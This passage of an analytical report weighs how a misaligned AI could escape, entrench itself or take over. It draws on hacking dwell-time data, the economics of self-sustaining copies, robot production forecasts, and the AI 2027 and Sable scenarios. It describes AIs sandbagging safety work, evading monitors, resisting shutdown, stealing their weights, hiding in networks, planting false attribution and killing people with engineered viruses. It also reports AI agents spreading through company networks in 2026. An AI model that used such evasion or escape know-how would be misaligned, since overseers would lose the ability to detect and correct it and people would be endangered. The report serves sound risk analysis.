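| All intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 | Undetected access | 14 days (median) |
| Espionage cases, and North Korean IT workers hired under false identities | Undetected access | 122 days (median for each group) |
| BRICKSTORM, malware that hides in network equipment | Undetected access | Nearly 400 days in some cases |
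| Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group | Access to some American infrastructure networks | At least 5 years |
| Conficker, a computer worm first seen in 2008 | Infections on nearly a million machines | 6 years after defenders took over its control addresses |
| Emotet, a criminal network of hijacked computers | The criminals' ability to rebuild | Back about 10 months after a police takedown in January 2021 |

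The first four rows show how long intruders had access before anyone disclosed or ended it. Conficker and Emotet show what can survive discovery, which matters more for entrenchment.

The overall median of 14 days is longer than the ten days Palisade used when it compared replication with detection. The median was 11 days in Mandiant's previous report, and Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to intruders who stay for long periods, often in network-edge equipment that security software doesn't monitor. But the median combines ransomware gangs, which reveal themselves when they demand payment, with spies, who hope never to be noticed.

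For an AI trying to hide, the espionage figure is the better guide. If every intruder faced the same constant daily risk of detection, a median of 14 days would mean that only about one in 420 lasted at least 122 days, but about half of the espionage cases lasted that long. All these figures leave out intruders nobody has found yet.

The North Korean workers get remote jobs at Western companies under false identities and send much of their pay to the regime. A misaligned AI with a convincing video image could try the same thing, and if it succeeded, it would gain an income and a legitimate login. But it would need to pass the identity checks that models have often failed.

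Defenders can't always remove an intruder completely after discovering it. Kutscher says BRICKSTORM routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up work. Many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so when they discover an intruder that arrived 400 days ago, they may be unable to tell how it got in or where else it went.

Conficker's survival was mostly harmless because a coalition of companies and researchers had taken over the internet addresses from which infected machines fetched their orders, and the worm's creators abandoned it. The owners of the remaining machines had little reason to clean them. An AI would be harder to neutralise in this way, since every full copy could make its own decisions. Cutting its communications would stop the copies from coordinating, but each could continue alone for as long as it had power and suitable hardware.

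Police in several countries seized the servers that ran the Emotet network and later removed the malware from infected computers. Criminals rebuilt the network within a year, partly by using machines that another criminal network had already infected. The police had not caught everyone who knew how to run Emotet. Similarly, authorities might shut down every server an AI was using and miss one stored copy of its weights.

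### What the record implies for each aim

Gartzke's argument is strongest against dominance. While systems were down, an AI would have to do something that people could never reverse, and the known outages lasted days or weeks. Dwell time would be of limited help, because the AI could not stay hidden once it openly defied governments. While hidden, it could plan a much larger attack than any in the table, but it would still need some physical means of preventing recovery.

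Entrenchment, by contrast, doesn't require the victim to stay weak. An AI can collect machines, money and helpers while everything appears normal, and the five years Volt Typhoon spent inside networks would be ample time for that. Gartzke's argument gives some reason to doubt that an AI could protect itself by threatening blackouts, since any demonstration would help defenders find and fix the weakness, but it hardly applies to an AI that makes no threats.

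It hardly applies to escape, because repairs do not undo copying. If an AI moved its weights to another machine during a one-hour outage, the copy would still be there after power was restored. The AI might not need an outage either. In Palisade's experiments, copying to an undefended machine took at most an hour, and the median intruder in Mandiant's cases had 336 hours. Stealing the weights of a leading model from a well-guarded company would take longer, though probably far less than five years.

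Gartzke treats espionage separately from war and calls it "by far the most compelling scenario" for how the internet might transform political conflict. He suggests that digital spies may be easier to detect than human ones because they leave traces in the files they open. Judging by Mandiant's figures, those traces often go unnoticed for months.

### Where the comparison breaks down

States have rarely used their full capacity for cyberattack. Around 2010, the American military prepared a plan called Nitro Zeus to disable Iran's air defences, communications and much of its power grid, but never carried it out. In 2011, the United States considered a cyberattack on Libya's air defences and decided against it. Stuxnet's creators limited how many computers the malware could affect when they used it to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, and they programmed it to shut itself down. The record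 is therefore better evidence of what governments chose to do than of the worst they could have done. An AI that expected to be deleted anyway would have less reason to hold back, although one that relied on the same power stations and data centres as its victims would have to take care not to disable them.

States also had armies, and in Georgia, Syria and Iran they used troops, aircraft or missiles to exploit the confusion hackers had created. An AI would need a substitute, whether robots or human allies, to exploit a disruption in the same way.

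A third difference makes hiding harder for an AI. Human spies work from elsewhere and send commands to the machines they have broken into. If the victim removes them, they lose their access and try again. An escaped AI would need computers to run on, and the best hiding places are too small for it. BRICKSTORM lasts so long partly because it runs on routers and similar devices that have very little storage and cannot run normal security software. Those devices could not run a large model either. An AI might use them to relay messages, but its copies would need powerful graphics processors, whose owners tend to notice when somebody else is using them.

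An AI that needs many machines would also be easier to find. Suppose that an AI runs on 100 stolen machines, that each has an even chance of going undetected for 122 days, and that the daily risk of detection is constant and independent for each machine. Somebody then has an even chance of finding at least one of them within about 29 hours. If the first discovery exposes the rest, the whole network may last little more than a day, but if discoveries don't expose other machines, about half will still be undetected after four months. How long the network lasts therefore depends heavily on how similar the break-ins look and how quickly victims warn one another. Renting machines under a false name would avoid some of this risk, but the AI would have to pay for them.

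An AI has one advantage over most hackers, who start outside the network they want to enter. It starts inside its developer's network, often with permission to run code and read files, which makes it more like the North Korean worker than the foreign spy. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of secrets stored in OpenAI's network within hours.

### Faster attacks and faster repairs

Attackers were already getting faster before AI made much difference. In 2022, criminal groups that broke into a network and passed their access to another group took a median of more than eight hours to do so. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools in advance. Kutscher also estimates that attackers now begin exploiting a new flaw an average of seven days before the software's maker releases a fix.

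AI played a modest part in these attacks. Mandiant found malware that queried language models during an attack and a program that used victims' own AI tools to search for useful files. But the firm does not regard AI as the direct cause of breaches in 2025, and it attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures.

The incidents of summer 2026 suggest this assessment is already out of date. Tuncdogan describes human teams taking months or years to work their way into a hardened network, while OpenAI's agents spread through dozens of Hugging Face's machines in about two days. The two timescales aren't directly comparable, because an internet company is a much easier target than a weapons factory with isolated networks. Still, hundreds of agents can try different routes at once and share what they learn, which should shorten the repeated searching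 that takes human teams so long.

Defenders can also use AI to read logs, spot unusual behaviour, write fixes and help rebuild systems, and Mandiant recommends it as a way for security teams to get more done. Organisations discovered 52% of intrusions without outside help in 2025, up from 43% the year before. But median dwell time still rose, partly because so many intruders had moved to equipment that defenders' tools couldn't monitor. AI analysis is of little use on that equipment unless defenders also collect data from it.

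Repair may be harder to speed up than attack. Software can restore a database in minutes once a clean copy exists, but people may still have to travel to a substation or deliver thousands of replacement laptops. Managers may also hesitate to reconnect systems until they are confident the intruder has gone. Gangs already take advantage of slow repairs by destroying backups. If AI helped attackers do this on a large scale, outages could become longer even as defenders' tools improved.

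If attack and defense sped up equally, the effects on escape, entrenchment and dominance would differ. If defenders detected intruders ten times faster, the median time to detection would fall from 14 days to about 34 hours, which is still plenty of time for an AI to copy itself out if that takes an hour. Detection would have to be 336 times faster to bring the median down to one hour, and half of all intruders would still have longer. A plan for entrenchment that took months might speed up about as much as the search for it, leaving its odds of success roughly unchanged. Dominance would probably become harder, because people would restore their computers sooner while the AI's factories would take nearly as long to build as before.

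This assumes defenders can trust their own AI tools. A more determined AI could hide alerts if it had monitoring credentials like those OpenAI's agents obtained. If a company's security staff relied on copies of the same model, they might also be relying on the intruder to investigate its own intrusion.

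## Projections of how an AI could sustain itself, with and without human labour

An escaped AI would need electricity, working chips and a building to house them, and for now people supply all of these. It might rent or steal what it needs, which could be enough for entrenchment. To survive without people, it would need fully automated power stations, mines and factories. Forecasts of when this could be possible range from within a few years to never.

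### Living off the human economy

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that AIs able to copy themselves and adapt to countermeasures could take humanity past a point of no return. If a processor costs $1 an hour to rent and an AI can reliably earn more than that, the AI can pay for a second copy, which can pay for a third. Segerie expected the number of copies to level off eventually, but thought the AI might by then be as hard to get rid of as an endemic virus. Shutting down the internet would starve cities, and copies stored on home computers would still survive.

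One commenter on the post thought that AIs of roughly human ability would struggle to live this way. They would be stuck at the fringes of society, constantly evading detection, and would have to fool the police too once they spent large sums. They would also need to improve as fast as the leading companies' models, with far less computing power. The commenter worried much more about the millions of other AIs, some perhaps misaligned, that companies would be trusting with sensitive work.

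Another commenter replied that people might still be unable to eradicate the escaped AIs. Nobody tracks most of the world's gaming and data-centre processors. AIs could pay people to buy them in shops, or to set up fake start-ups that order them in bulk. Even if the United States and its allies confiscated such chips, other countries might not. The AIs could also split into dozens or hundreds of "cells" with different security habits, so that finding one would not expose the rest. Insurgents and hacker networks have often survived determined efforts to eliminate them.

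Some arithmetic shows what this argument needs. Suppose there are 50 cells, and the police have a 90% chance of finding each one in any given year. Their chance of finding all 50 in the first year is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or about half a percent. But if the survivors never set up new cells, the chance that all 50 are gone rises to about 60% after two years and 95% after three. To keep their numbers steady, the AIs would need each surviving cell to found nine more every year. Rebuilding therefore matters at least as much as hiding. The calculation also treats each discovery as independent, which is generous to the AIs, because copies of one model might well choose similar hiding places.

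Large models might not need a proper data centre either. One participant considered a model with 10 trillion parameters, split across 20 machines with eight high-end processors each. The machines would need to exchange about 32 kilobytes for every token, the piece of a word that a model reads or writes at each step. An ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabyte per second could carry the data for at most about 30,000 tokens a second. At half that rate, each machine would use perhaps 20–25% of its computing power, which the participant considered borderline but probably workable. Someone else said they had rented three such machines the week before without any identity check. The checks that models failed to pass in *RepliBench* only stop an AI from using providers that carry them out.

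The commenter who proposed the cells expected people to shut these AIs out of most of the supply of processors, and did not claim that they could hold even 5% of the world's total. He expected their position to get worse as manufacturers and governments took more care over new chips. He also said that the skills needed to survive like this would not be enough for takeover. If an AI kept the same amount of hardware while the world's total doubled every year, its share would fall to one thirty-second of its original size in five years. The AI might remain entrenched throughout, even as it got further from dominance.

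A pause in AI development could reverse that decline, because escaped AIs might keep improving while companies did not. The sceptic expected that a world able to coordinate a big slowdown could also severely restrict the escaped AIs. Another participant replied that this would reduce the danger but not remove it, and guessed that powerful escaped AIs could make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. Restrictions would probably be easier to enforce on large data centres than on chips that people already own.

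### What has changed since 2024

The participants in 2024 thought an AI would need to be at least a decent software engineer to survive at large. That is no longer much of an obstacle. In spring 2026, the AI safety research group Redwood Research's post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* described models doing what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on large software projects. The models often set poor priorities, but they could test their work and correct it. An AI in hiding would have less chance to learn from its mistakes, because a single mistake, such as choosing the wrong landlord, could lead to a police raid.

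Models have copied themselves in laboratory tests, and small models have run on household devices, so an AI of modest ability may not need processors that governments would think to track. The main dispute was over whether a population of AIs could earn enough to cover its costs for months while people tried to remove it, and nobody has yet shown this.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, considers three extreme measures against a dangerous AI that has spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can disable electronics over a huge area; a global internet shutdown; and specialised AI built to fight the rogue one. An AI that only a pulse or a shutdown could remove would already be entrenched.

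### What it would take to survive without people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a much more demanding milestone, self-sufficiency, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The definition includes the machines the AIs depend on as well as the software.

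To avoid powering down, the AIs would first need robots to maintain the power supply, repair the data centres and replace worn-out equipment. To increase their numbers, they might begin by making their code more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new buildings and power stations for them. Over longer periods, they would need substitutes for scarce materials and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

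An AI that knows how to run a power station does not meet the definition if people still do the physical work there. Cotra expects this gap between ability and use to be short, because chip makers and AI companies would hurry to automate whatever they could. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

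Lee's main reason is his experience with delivery robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though he knows of no major breakthrough they needed. He expects practical problems like repairs and thin profit margins to slow the spread of humanoid robots too. Cotra could reply that delivering lunch was never very profitable, whereas a shortage of AI chips gives companies a strong reason to automate chip production.

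### Robot hands and durability

Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful yet because they have "bad brains". If so, better AI could quickly make existing bodies more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Robots dance well, but picking up a fragile object takes precise force, and human hands have far better touch sensors than robots do. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels. She added that robots might manage with other sensors, as self-driving cars do with lasers and radar.

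Experience with remote-controlled machines and simple prosthetics supports Cotra on this point, because it shows that crude hands can do skilled work when a good enough mind controls them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have used remote-controlled machines to build structures underwater and perform surgery. Some amputees farm and weld with a simple two-pronged hook that has no sense of touch.

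Lee's other complaint is about wear, and these examples do not answer it. A human body can work for decades and heals from cuts, whereas a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is hardly worth buying. Remote manipulators were worth their cost mainly where a person could not go. An AI that had to run a whole economy with robots would need them to be cheap to maintain everywhere, including where people now do the job easily.

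### Making enough robots

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

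Denain and Rivière also asked what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027. New factories would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The worst shortage would probably be of precision reducers, the gear mechanisms that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current supplies would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. They conclude that factories could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Hands as complex as those on Tesla's Optimus robot could triple the number of reducers each humanoid needs, which might reduce the number of robots built.

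Whether that is enough depends on how long the robots last. In a steady state, the number of working robots equals yearly production multiplied by average working life.

| Humanoids made per year | If each lasts a week | If each lasts a year | If each lasts five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | about 300 | 16,000 | 80,000 |
| 3 million | about 58,000 | 3 million | 15 million |
| 10 million | about 190,000 | 10 million | 50 million |

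Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. Production rates that Denain and Rivière consider achievable could sustain that many robots if each lasted a year, but not if each lasted a week. Repairs would improve the figures in the first column but would take labour. Other kinds of robot could also do part of the work.

If production reached 10 million a year in 2030 and then doubled annually, the total would pass 100 million in about 2033. That is faster than Lee expects, but it assumes a useful, durable robot exists in 2027. Cotra and Lee disagree more about when such a robot will exist than about how fast factories could build it. Lee agrees that growth becomes fairly predictable once it has properly begun.

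Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion. Producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to operate them. A misaligned AI could hardly do this in secret, but it might not need to, because people would be building the robots for their own profit.

Growth could speed up once robots did the building. Today a new factory is of little use without new workers, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If factories could also make robots to staff them, nearly all of their output could go into further factories. Using US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment they hold, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction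 time. Growth would be slower at first, with electricity generation taking about four years to double for the first time. Binder assumes AI can already do all human cognitive work and does not estimate when that will happen.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing, and nobody has recorded much of this knowledge.

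Cotra answers that companies could train AIs on these jobs, because automating them would be profitable. Cotra adds that more capable AIs could work out what they didn't know by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from their mistakes. Lee isn't sure that companies would gain much from automating the workers' jobs, since factories have presumably automated the routine tasks already. Cotra replies that AI companies want far more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer, can make, so anything that helps to open new factories would be valuable.

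Both could be right, depending on when the people disappear. If AIs had spent years working in the factories, they would have acquired much of the knowledge before then. If an AI killed everybody earlier, it would face Lee's empty factory, probably with the power failing. Collier also pointed out that companies have less reason to train AIs for obscure jobs further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those jobs, so her forecast depends heavily on robots that can learn unfamiliar work.

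### Routes that need fewer robots

Cotra thinks a highly intelligent AI might also sustain itself without robots, by directing laboratory research and creating tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee doesn't rule it out, but he compares it to building an artificial bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet engineers are nowhere near making a machine that can land on a branch with a bird's energy efficiency. Such technology might take decades, even with many clever AIs working on it.

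A less exotic possibility is that an AI could live off what people left behind. In one online debate, a sceptic argued that AIs could not outlast humanity for long because the electricity grid would collapse within days. Another participant imagined a human-level AI on a single chip, with its own solar panel and two robots. Solar panels can last 30 years, and some processors reportedly last for decades, so the AI could collect more of both from empty houses and gradually build more robots. It could also make chips by a slow, simple method that no company would find profitable. The sceptic conceded that an AI with off-grid power could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

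If this argument is right, an AI would need far less industry on the first day. But it depends on the assumptions that a human-level AI can run on very little hardware and that its first robots can repair each other before they fail. Relying on both without testing them would be an enormous risk for an AI.

### Keeping some humans

An AI that still needed people for physical work might not need their expertise. Cotra suggests a weaker milestone than full self-sufficiency, in which people wearing head cameras and earpieces do physical work by following an AI's instructions, without having to understand chip making themselves. Lee expects this to be possible at least a decade before full self-sufficiency if people were willing to do it, though he hopes they wouldn't be.

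Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI would need to sustain itself. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the work and perhaps only thousands of humans filling the gaps. Lee thinks far more would be necessary, possibly tens of millions. Even if machines did 99% of every job, someone would have to be on site for the rest, and a person at a mine in Chile can't also be climbing a telephone pole or crawling under a building in another country.

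Lee's point about geography is strong. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A thousand people could cover only about 240 posts, which is very few for a supply chain that includes mines, power stations and chip factories. Cotra's number would be more realistic if AIs first redesigned the chain to use fewer sites, or if robots could keep sites running until a travelling repair crew arrived.

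Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people, and Lee did not dispute this. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole chain of work involved and track how the number falls. Once it reached thousands or hundreds, an AI might need only a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He may be right about growth, but an economy 20 times larger would still stop if it relied on people for one essential task and they all died.

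### How self-sufficiency changes the timing

Cotra's milestone limits the fastest kinds of takeover, because an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own hardware would stop running once that hardware failed. This would deter an AI that understood the problem and wanted to survive, but not one that cared only about the next few weeks or wrongly believed it was ready. Cotra expects a period in which nobody can tell whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable, and an AI might be unsure too.

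An AI that ruled people could keep them running the power stations, so it would not have to wait for machines that could replace them. Planned Obsolescence says AIs might take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on humans for important physical work.

| What the AIs depend on | If they killed everyone | If they controlled people instead |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of millions of workers | Their hardware would fail | They would have to keep a large workforce obedient |
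| Thousands of directed workers | Their hardware would still fail, perhaps more slowly | A small group of helpers might be enough |
| No human labour | They could survive | They could dispense with the workers at any time |

In the first case, the AIs' control might fall short of dominance. Tens of millions of workers could still overrule the AIs by stopping work, though they would suffer terribly themselves. The AIs would need to prevent a general strike for as long as they depended on these workers. That would be much easier if they depended on only a few thousand workers, under constant watch.

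How long an AI would have to disrupt humanity to achieve dominance depends heavily on how much people have already built. An AI that attacked before the necessary robots and factories existed would have to hold off humanity for the years needed to build them. If it waited while people automated the economy themselves, most of that work would be finished before the attack began, and the attack might need only days.

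### When AIs outproduce people at everything

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divided automation into stages by what would happen if people left a sector of the economy. If all farmers stopped work today, machines would produce nothing. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce at least something without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the humans. At "supremacy", output would rise if the humans left. Chess has already reached that stage, because a human partner only slows a strong chess program down.

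Cotra applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, by which she means the whole chain from power stations to chips. Adequacy in production is close to bare self-sufficiency. According to Redwood Research, her median date for parity in production is mid-2032. The Redwood post gives late 2034 for a similar milestone that also covers winning wars. Both dates fall well within the twenty-year period in which Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency below one in ten.

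Subtracting one of these median dates from another will probably overestimate how much warning people would get. The Redwood post's median dates for parity in AI research and for AI that beats top human experts at any remote work are 3.5 years apart. But if parity arrives before 2035, the post's estimate of the delay between the two is only about 1.75 years. Each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and those chances add up to push the later median back.

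Cotra thinks it would be "trivial" for AIs to take over the world once they had reached supremacy in production. To reach that point, they would have to master mining, construction, engineering and many other physical and scientific skills. She infers that they would also beat humans at any physical contest with a clear result, including blowing things up. By then, every country would rely on a fully automated military, because one with human soldiers would lose. People would have neither the weapons nor the industry to resist.

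The inference from industrial to military strength is plausible, since armies need factories and Binder also expects an automated economy to outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon. The word "trivial" requires the further assumption that the AIs would act together, which Carlsmith thinks needs explaining. But if most of the AIs running the armies and factories were copies of one model, they might act together and leave nobody to defend humanity.

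## Takeover scenarios and crisis exercises

AIs could run the world's armies and factories only if people put them in charge or the AIs took charge themselves. Two well-known stories from 2025 follow these routes in detail. Neither story has the AI black out cities or cut off telephones to stop people from responding. RAND wrote a third scenario, which begins with an attack on power and water systems, to see how officials might react.

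Whoever writes a takeover scenario decides how long each step takes and whether anyone notices, so the scenario can show that a series of events is coherent but not that it is likely. Adding detail also makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a takeover story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. The chance of a takeover by any route could be much higher, because an AI would not have to take those particular steps.

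### An AI with no reason to escape

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company two months ahead of its Chinese rival. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. It cares about people's preferences roughly as much as most people care about insects' preferences.

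Agent-4 never tries to break out of its data centre, because staying is more useful. As long as it appears loyal, OpenBrain will give it more responsibility and let it design the next model, which it plans to make loyal to itself. Its copies don't mind being shut down, since the group carries on without them. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 reasoned similarly when they sacrificed their own runs to help the others.

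OpenBrain becomes suspicious of Agent-4 within weeks. An older model, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 does some safety research better when random noise is added to its internal workings, as if it had been using part of its intelligence to sabotage the task. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. In October, a committee of company and government representatives considers whether to stop using Agent-4. The evidence is circumstantial and China is close behind, so the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.

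AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario with three closely matched companies, reports that Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote an ending that branches off at this point, in which OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Cyber disruption has no effect on which ending happens. In the other ending, the committee decides not to stop, even though the AI's dwell time is over, every telephone works, and OpenBrain and the government had agreed in August on an emergency shutdown system for data centres where anything looked suspicious.

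After the vote, people hand over what an escaped AI would have had to steal. The successor, Agent-5, soon advises senior officials, who come to depend on it. It could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it prefers lobbying and office politics. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future.

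In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs each point to the other side's weapons to persuade their governments to automate the military. Investors put trillions of dollars into special economic zones, where displaced workers build factories by following Agent-5's instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month, a higher rate than Denain and Rivière thought plausible for 2030. This rate is possible in the story only because superintelligent managers design the robots and build the factories much faster than people could.

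In 2029 the two AIs agree to replace themselves with a single successor that serves them both, and present this to the public as a peace treaty. The successor waits until mid-2030. It then spreads a dozen biological weapons that infect almost everyone without symptoms, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. The disruption window in this final attack is very short because the AIs have spent more than two years making sure a short one would be enough.

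The dates in *AI 2027* are earlier than most of its authors expected. Their median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to the current foreword.

### An AI that steals its own weights

SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, retells the book's story of an AI that escapes. A company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 processors for 16 hours to work on mathematics problems. After an hour, Sable's way of thinking has changed so much that monitors trained to spot thoughts of escape no longer work reliably. Sable knows that Galvanic will use the night's results to train it further, so it repeats certain thoughts while it solves problems, and the training builds those thoughts into every later copy. According to passages quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario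 in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back to avoid attention.

Days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. The copies start to coordinate, steal the eight-terabyte file that holds Sable's weights, and obtain 2,000 processors through some mix of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted server time. At one gigabyte a second, copying the file would take a little over two hours. At $1 an hour each, renting the processors would cost about $17.5 million a year, roughly four times the ransom Colonial Pipeline paid. Criminals already raise sums like that, and getting the weights out of a well-guarded company would probably be harder than raising the money.

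Sable then breaks back into Galvanic and replaces a smaller public model, Sable-mini, with a model it designed. Over the next two months, copies of Sable-mini earn money as remote freelancers, scam people, befriend the lonely and supply tools to criminals. By now Sable is well entrenched, and nobody is looking for it.

Sable goes further because, three months later, its main worry is that somebody will build a competing AI. It corrupts other companies' training runs and stirs up scandals about them, but it cannot reach some military laboratories whose networks have no outside connection. The story illustrates the standard argument that an AI remains at risk while humans keep their power.

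Sable still needs people to maintain its hardware, so it can't kill everyone. It designs a contagious virus that causes twelve types of cancer about a month after a mild, cold-like illness. People turn over every processor in the world to Sable-mini, which can design a cure for each patient, so Sable can choose whom to save. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population is dead and resistance to automation has disappeared. Factories start building humanoid robots to replace the missing workers. Three years after its first run, Sable understands its own mind well enough to redesign it and rapidly becomes superintelligent. It develops molecular factories in about a week and no longer needs people. The heat from its reactors eventually boils the oceans.

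| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI escape? | No. It stays where its developer put it until people deploy it more widely | Yes. It steals its own weights after its release to customers |
| How does it gain resources? | Companies and governments give it computing power, factories and weapons | Theft, fraud, blackmail and paid work at first. During the epidemic, people give it the world's processors |
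| What finally defeats humanity? | Biological weapons, followed by drones | A virus weakens humanity, and technology invented by a superintelligence finishes it off |
| How much time passes? | 3 months from Agent-4 to the last realistic chance of control, then about 2½ years to the attack | Days from the first run to release, at least 5 months from the release of Sable-mini to the virus, and 3 years from the first run to superintelligence |
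| Does cyber disruption do any of the work? | Almost none. The AIs quietly subvert the systems that monitor them | Some. Hacking gets Sable out and holds back rival AIs, but it doesn't stop people from responding |

In both stories, the AI gains most of its power when people give it resources for reasons that seem good at the time. Agent-4 expects this, so it can skip escape. Sable escapes first, but the 2,000 processors it steals are trivial compared with what people give it once they need a cure.

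Yudkowsky and Soares do not think a real AI would necessarily take three years. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible case. They consider it entirely plausible that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself and got a superintelligence straight away. The story's five months of scams and freelancing are therefore not meant as a forecast of how long people would have to respond.

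*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers only the ending of its Sable story as a prediction. It compares the ending to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human: anyone can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. But a chess program starts with the same pieces as its opponent, whereas Sable starts with a few stolen machines in a world that people run. Even a very strong program will lose to a good player if it gives up enough pieces at the start. The book's website, If Anyone Builds It, calls the ending a best guess at what is physically possible, but that doesn't settle how soon an AI could do it or whether people could stop it first.

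AI in Context made a video version in which Sable is more like today's models. It thinks in words, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself directly. AI in Context wanted to show that the danger might not depend on a major breakthrough. But monitors can read words much more easily than strings of numbers, so this version would probably find it harder to stay hidden.

### A cyberattack with no known author

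*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. In each run, between 11 and 14 people spent two hours playing the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first turn, a massive cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks are coming in from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the officials learn that AI agents carried out the attacks on their own. The agents are spreading through the world's digital systems and taking over factories, and they have not said what they want.

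The players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted to move quickly to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its close cooperation.

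Uncertainty about who is attacking can lengthen the disruption window even when officials' phones and computers still work. Officials can wait until they know more, or they can act on a guess and lose more time if it is wrong. Suppose an AI's copies double every three days. If officials wait a week, the copies multiply about fivefold. If officials then spend two more weeks mistakenly mobilising against China, there will be 128 times as many copies as at the start, and China may no longer be willing to help.

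An AI could cause this deliberately by planting evidence pointing to another country. Anonymity is a weakness for an attacker that wants concessions, as Gartzke argued, but an attacker that only needs time would benefit from it.

The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, and suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps could slow a rogue AI during the week of uncertainty without provoking China. But the players doubted that the government could do much of this. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of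 the telephone network. They also disagreed about whether to ask the public to destroy suspicious robots, since people might wreck machines that the response needed.

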